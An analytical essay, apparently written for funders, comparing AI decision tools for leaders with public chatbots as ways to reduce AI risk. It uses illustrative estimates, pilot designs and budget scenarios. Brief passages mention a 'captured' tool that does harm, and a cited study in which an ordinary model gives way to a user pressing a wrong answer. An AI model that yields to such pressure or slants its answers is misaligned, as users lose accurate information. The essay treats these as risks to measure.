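Every input below is illustrative. A few are loosely based on evidence, but nobody has measured any of them for decisions about AI. The example also assumes that the two options cost the same.

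| Leaders | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Try the tool | 38% | 38% |
| Use it when it matters | 30% of those | 11.4% |
| Change their choice for the better | 5% of those | 0.57% |
| Fall in risk from the better choice | 2 percentage points | 1.14 in 10,000 |

| Public | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adults reached | 10 million of 250 million | 4% |
| Use it on the issue | 20% of those | 0.8% |
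| Change their view | 25% of those | 0.2 points of opinion |
| Added chance of a law | Half a point per point of opinion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in risk from the law | 2 percentage points | 0.2 in 10,000 |

Targeting leaders scores nearly six times higher than targeting the public. Both results look tiny, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. At that rate, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.2 in 10,000 is worth $200 a person, or $50 billion across 250 million adults. It would still be worth $50 million if the estimate were a thousand times too high, so the ranking matters more to a small funder than the totals.

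The 38% is the share of invited Brazilian mayors who attended the session on tax letters. Attending raised use of the letters by about 10 percentage points. The example assumes an effect of only 1.5 points among leaders who try the tool (5% of 30%), because decisions about AI are harder to change.

The inputs for the general public may be too high. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British voters after the 2024 election and found that 32% of chatbot users had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs. Fewer would ask about any single issue, so the 20% input is probably too high.

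Together, 20% and 25% imply that opinion shifts by five points among everyone the tool reaches. Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion and found that it shifted support by only about one point, with a margin of error that excludes five. A one-point shift would reduce the public's figure to 0.04 in 10,000, though a tool that people open to learn about a law might shift opinion more.

The estimate of how much opinion affects law is the weakest input. By Gilens and Page's figures, each extra percentage point of support among affluent people goes with a rise of nearly half a point in a policy's chance of adoption, but they found almost no such effect for average citizens.

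### What reverses the ranking

| Change to the example | Leaders, per 10,000 | Public, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 0.2 |
| Default assistants reach 100 million adults | 1.14 | 2 |
| Competition binds leaders, so only 0.5% change course | 0.114 | 0.2 |
| 100 million reached, but only 40% of the shift lasts until the vote | 1.14 | 0.8 |
| Chance of capture is 45% for the leaders' tool and 10% for the public's | 0.114 | 0.16 |

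The public option could plausibly reach 100 million people through assistants they already use. States United cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about four in ten American adults used chatbots to search for information. If nothing else changes, the public option does better than targeting leaders once it reaches 57 million people. It also does better at 10 million if fewer than about 0.9% of the leaders who use the tool change their choice.

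The 40% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that roughly that share of a conversation's effect remained a month later. People who ask an assistant about the law several times may keep more of the effect.

The capture figures assume that a captured tool does as much harm as an honest one does good. If the chance of capture is *q*, the expected benefit is (1 − 2*q*) times the original figure, so it turns negative once capture is more likely than not. At a 20% chance of capture, the leaders' figure falls from 1.14 to 0.68. If people trust the captured tool so much that it does twice as much harm as an honest one does good, the break-even chance of capture drops from one in two to one in three.

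The estimated advantage of targeting leaders is also smaller than the likely error in the estimate. If each of the four inputs is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nine. That gives a range for leaders of about 0.13 to 10 in 10,000, which includes the estimate of 0.2 for the public.

### What the formula leaves out

The two audiences influence each other. If public concern raises the share of leaders who change course from 5% to 6%, that adds 0.23 in 10,000, slightly more than the public's whole direct effect in the first example. Better tools for legislative staff could also make a law more effective once voters demand one. Adding the two audiences' effects together involves some double counting, since a law may require what a leader would have done anyway, but with chances this small it hardly affects the total.

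Multiplying averages also assumes that the leaders who use the tool are typical. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues found that mayors with a degree were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than those without. If cautious executives adopt the tool and reckless ones don't, the better choices may cut risk by half a point instead of two, which would lower the leaders' figure to about 0.29.

A funder might fund a tool for each audience so that one project survives if the other fails. This gives little protection if both tools rely on the same model and share its weaknesses, because the same error could cause both to fail.

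The formula also leaves out the cost of earning trust. An office may need a year of security reviews and routine forecasts before anyone relies on the tool for something important. If that costs $500,000 and the office then uses the tool for ten big decisions, the cost is $50,000 per decision, compared with $500,000 if it uses the tool for only one. This favours offices that will still be making important choices in a few years.

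### How much to spend on finding out

A pilot can measure whether people use the tool, whether their judgement improves and whether they choose differently, but it cannot measure the fall in catastrophe risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to value grants to reduce existential risk, rates randomised trials of the final outcome as impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results instead.

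The example gives a rough limit on what that knowledge is worth. Suppose there is an even chance that competition constrains leaders and, separately, an even chance that a company will put the public tool in its default assistant. Targeting leaders is then worth 0.63 in 10,000 on average (midway between 1.14 and 0.114), and targeting the public is worth 1.1 in 10,000 (midway between 2 and 0.2). A funder who has to choose without knowing either outcome should pick the public, although targeting leaders had the higher value in the original comparison.

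A funder who knew both answers could pick the better option in each of the four possible cases, for an average of about 1.34. If benefits are proportional to spending, learning both answers for certain would be worth up to about 18% of the budget. Real pilots leave doubt, so they are worth less unless they also produce something useful, such as a working tool in several offices.

### A pilot for leaders

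*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a trial design that suits offices making many decisions. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. The design shows how people's use of the tool changes with experience. Only 51 of the 274 past trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with such changes.

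With invented scores out of 100 for the quality of advice in the sixth month, the results might look like this:

| Office's access | Score |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 60 |
| Gets it for the first time in month six | 66 |
| Has had it for all six months | 63 |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 55 |

A trial of first use would measure a six-point gain from the tool. The lasting gain is only three points, perhaps because advisers have stopped checking its work. An office that loses the tool does five points worse than if it had never had it, which matters if the supplier might raise prices.

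The cheaper design suggested earlier, using the tool on a random half of an office's submissions, can give a biased answer. Wang and Baiocchi show that this happens when experience with the tool changes how people handle the other half. Randomising whole offices avoids most of that problem and stops colleagues from sharing the tool across groups. The builder should also keep the same model for the whole pilot, since any improvement from an upgrade in month four would look like users learning to work with the tool.

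A funder could recruit 24 offices and assign six to each pattern of access. The funder should record how many offices refused, because that number goes into the formula. Advisers record their recommendations before opening the tool, as in the March example, and forecast a few events whose outcomes will be known within months. Offices without the tool do the same, since people also change their minds for other reasons.

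Even this pilot would provide little evidence of how often leaders change course. If each office makes ten decisions, the tool will be available for about 120. At the example's rate of 30%, advisers will use it on 36 of them. If 5% of uses change the choice, the funder should expect about two changes, but would see none 16% of the time. If competition binds leaders and the true rate is only 0.5%, the funder would see none 83% of the time. Seeing no changes would multiply the odds that competition binds leaders by about five, which is useful but not conclusive. The forecasts supply more data, and interviews can show whether a leader rejected the advice as wrong or accepted it and raced anyway.

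The funder should also write down a prediction of the pilot's results before it starts, which makes it harder to call a disappointing result "promising" afterwards. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities*, collected such forecasts for the trials in American cities and found that the forecasts overstated how much the evidence would matter.

AI can also forecast the pilot's results. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested models on 3,068 results from 39 papers and sees considerable scope for such forecasts to inform decisions. Fuller descriptions of a study may improve the forecasts, so the funder should give the model the whole pilot plan.

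### A pilot for the public

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, is a good template for testing these tools. Around the November 2024 election, the researchers randomly gave California voters either a chatbot containing the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide, and surveyed them in three waves. Voters with the chatbot gave better answers to in-depth questions. Because the comparison group also had a guide, the result shows what the chatbot added beyond the guide itself.

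*AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, a registered trial in Benin, gives one group a chatbot through WhatsApp, a second group the same chatbot with a fact-checking service, and a third group neither. This separates the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the fact-checking service. The researchers also collect usage logs, so they don't have to rely on people's memories.

The AI policy quiz suggested earlier needs at least three groups, using the improved assistant, an ordinary assistant and web search.

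Smaller effects take more participants to detect. Detecting a five-point difference in support between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 40,000 in each. An AI company testing its own product can afford the larger test, but most nonprofits can't.

A paid session can show whether the tool works, but not how often people would use it. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in their persuasion group to encounter the topic. After five weeks only a third had, and they had to add an economics story and suggested topics to the home screen to reach 60%. A funder should let some participants use the assistant freely for a couple of months before trusting any estimate of usage.

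### Scoring accuracy separately

Users can be more satisfied with a less accurate tool. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of the same model that were given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But people who discussed policy or revised emails with the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The finished emails were about equally good with either version, so the extra accuracy didn't visibly help with that task.

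Confidence is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice made people more confident and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. Anyone running a pilot has to check that the two rise together.

An average accuracy score can also hide the people the tool harms. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, had people forecast real events with and without AI. On the study's scoring scale, zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 25.

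| Group | People | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly copied the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Argued back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

Of the 42 people with AI, nine did about as well as a prediction market (3.5), and another nine did worse than if they had said 50% every time. The average for all 42 was about 13.6, which on its own makes the tool look almost useless. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so their habits may not have caused the difference. But a funder who saw this pattern should try training before abandoning the tool.

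Use of the tools should also be scored separately. About 70% of the people in the Copilot pilot at Britain's Department for Business and Trade were volunteers, and only 32% returned a diary, so keen users may have been overrepresented. But the department counted time spent on unused outputs as a loss, and other pilots should do the same.

### Results that should change the plan

The funder should write down in advance which results would move the money. Otherwise the team running each pilot will find reasons to continue.

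| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Advisers' forecasts improve, but leaders point to rivals and change nothing | Move money to the public, or to tools for checking agreements |
| Advisers have stopped opening the tool by the third decision | Change the format or the champion once, then leave that office |
| The leaders' tool is no more accurate than an ordinary chatbot | Stop building it and help offices use the chatbot well |
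| The improved assistant teaches people no more than web search | Stop funding the public version |
| An AI company agrees to adopt a change that worked in the trial | Move money to the public |
| An audit finds answers slanted towards a sponsor or user | Pause that tool, and any other built on the same model |

### When to split the budget

Splitting the budget makes sense when the best uses of the money for one audience run out. Suppose the full budget would equip 30 offices. The ten best-placed contribute 0.8 in 10,000, the next ten 0.25 and the last ten 0.09, for a total of 1.14. If spending a third of the budget on the public would contribute 0.15, equipping 20 offices and spending the rest on the public would raise the total to 1.2. That is a gain of about 5%, so a funder with few staff might reasonably decide that a second programme isn't worth the trouble.

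High starting costs are a reason to concentrate spending. If security reviews and custom software cost $600,000 before the first office can use the tool, spending half of a $1 million budget on leaders would not be enough for any office to use it. A funder in that position could put $800,000 into offices and $200,000 into testing public assistants, which doesn't require building a new one.

### If the decisions are months or years away

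Neither option helps if it arrives after the decision, so the table shows the earlier figures multiplied by an invented probability that each option is ready in time. The public tool's assumed reach is 100 million people.

| Critical decision | Leaders' tool in use by then | Leaders, per 10,000 | Law in force by then | Public, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In six months | 50% | 0.57 | 5% | 0.1 |
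| In four years | 90% | 1.03 | 60% | 1.2 |

With only months left, the funder should start with offices that already trust the builder and evaluators who already have access to companies' private evidence. A full six-month pilot would take up the remaining time, so the builder can instead record forecasts during real decisions and fix problems along the way. An AI company could improve its default assistant within weeks, but voters and legislators would still need longer to act.

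If the decision is years away, the public work should start early because its effects build slowly. MIT News describes a study by Caughey and Warshaw of American state policy from 1936 to 2014, which found that policy follows public opinion, but that large shifts come from small responses adding up over many years. Work with leaders can begin with two or three offices, enough to build a track record. Equipping dozens of offices at once would be wasteful because many of the trained staff would change jobs before the decision.

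The order of work within each programme changes too. Forethought points out that some of today's work will soon be obsolete, so it can make sense to delay a job that AI will be able to do cheaply later. Faster AI won't necessarily speed up work that depends on people, such as winning an office's trust or recording how experts reach a decision. Forethought recommends starting the recording now. A funder with four years could pay for both of these first and leave most of the software until it is cheaper to build.

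Nobody knows which case applies, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace makes it risky to count on having years. If the two cases are equally likely, targeting leaders averages 0.80 in the table and targeting the public averages 0.65, which is too close to decide between them. But a funder who starts with the public and turns to leaders a year later will miss any decision due in six months. Starting with a few leaders' offices prepares for such a decision and leaves money to begin the slow public work in the same year.
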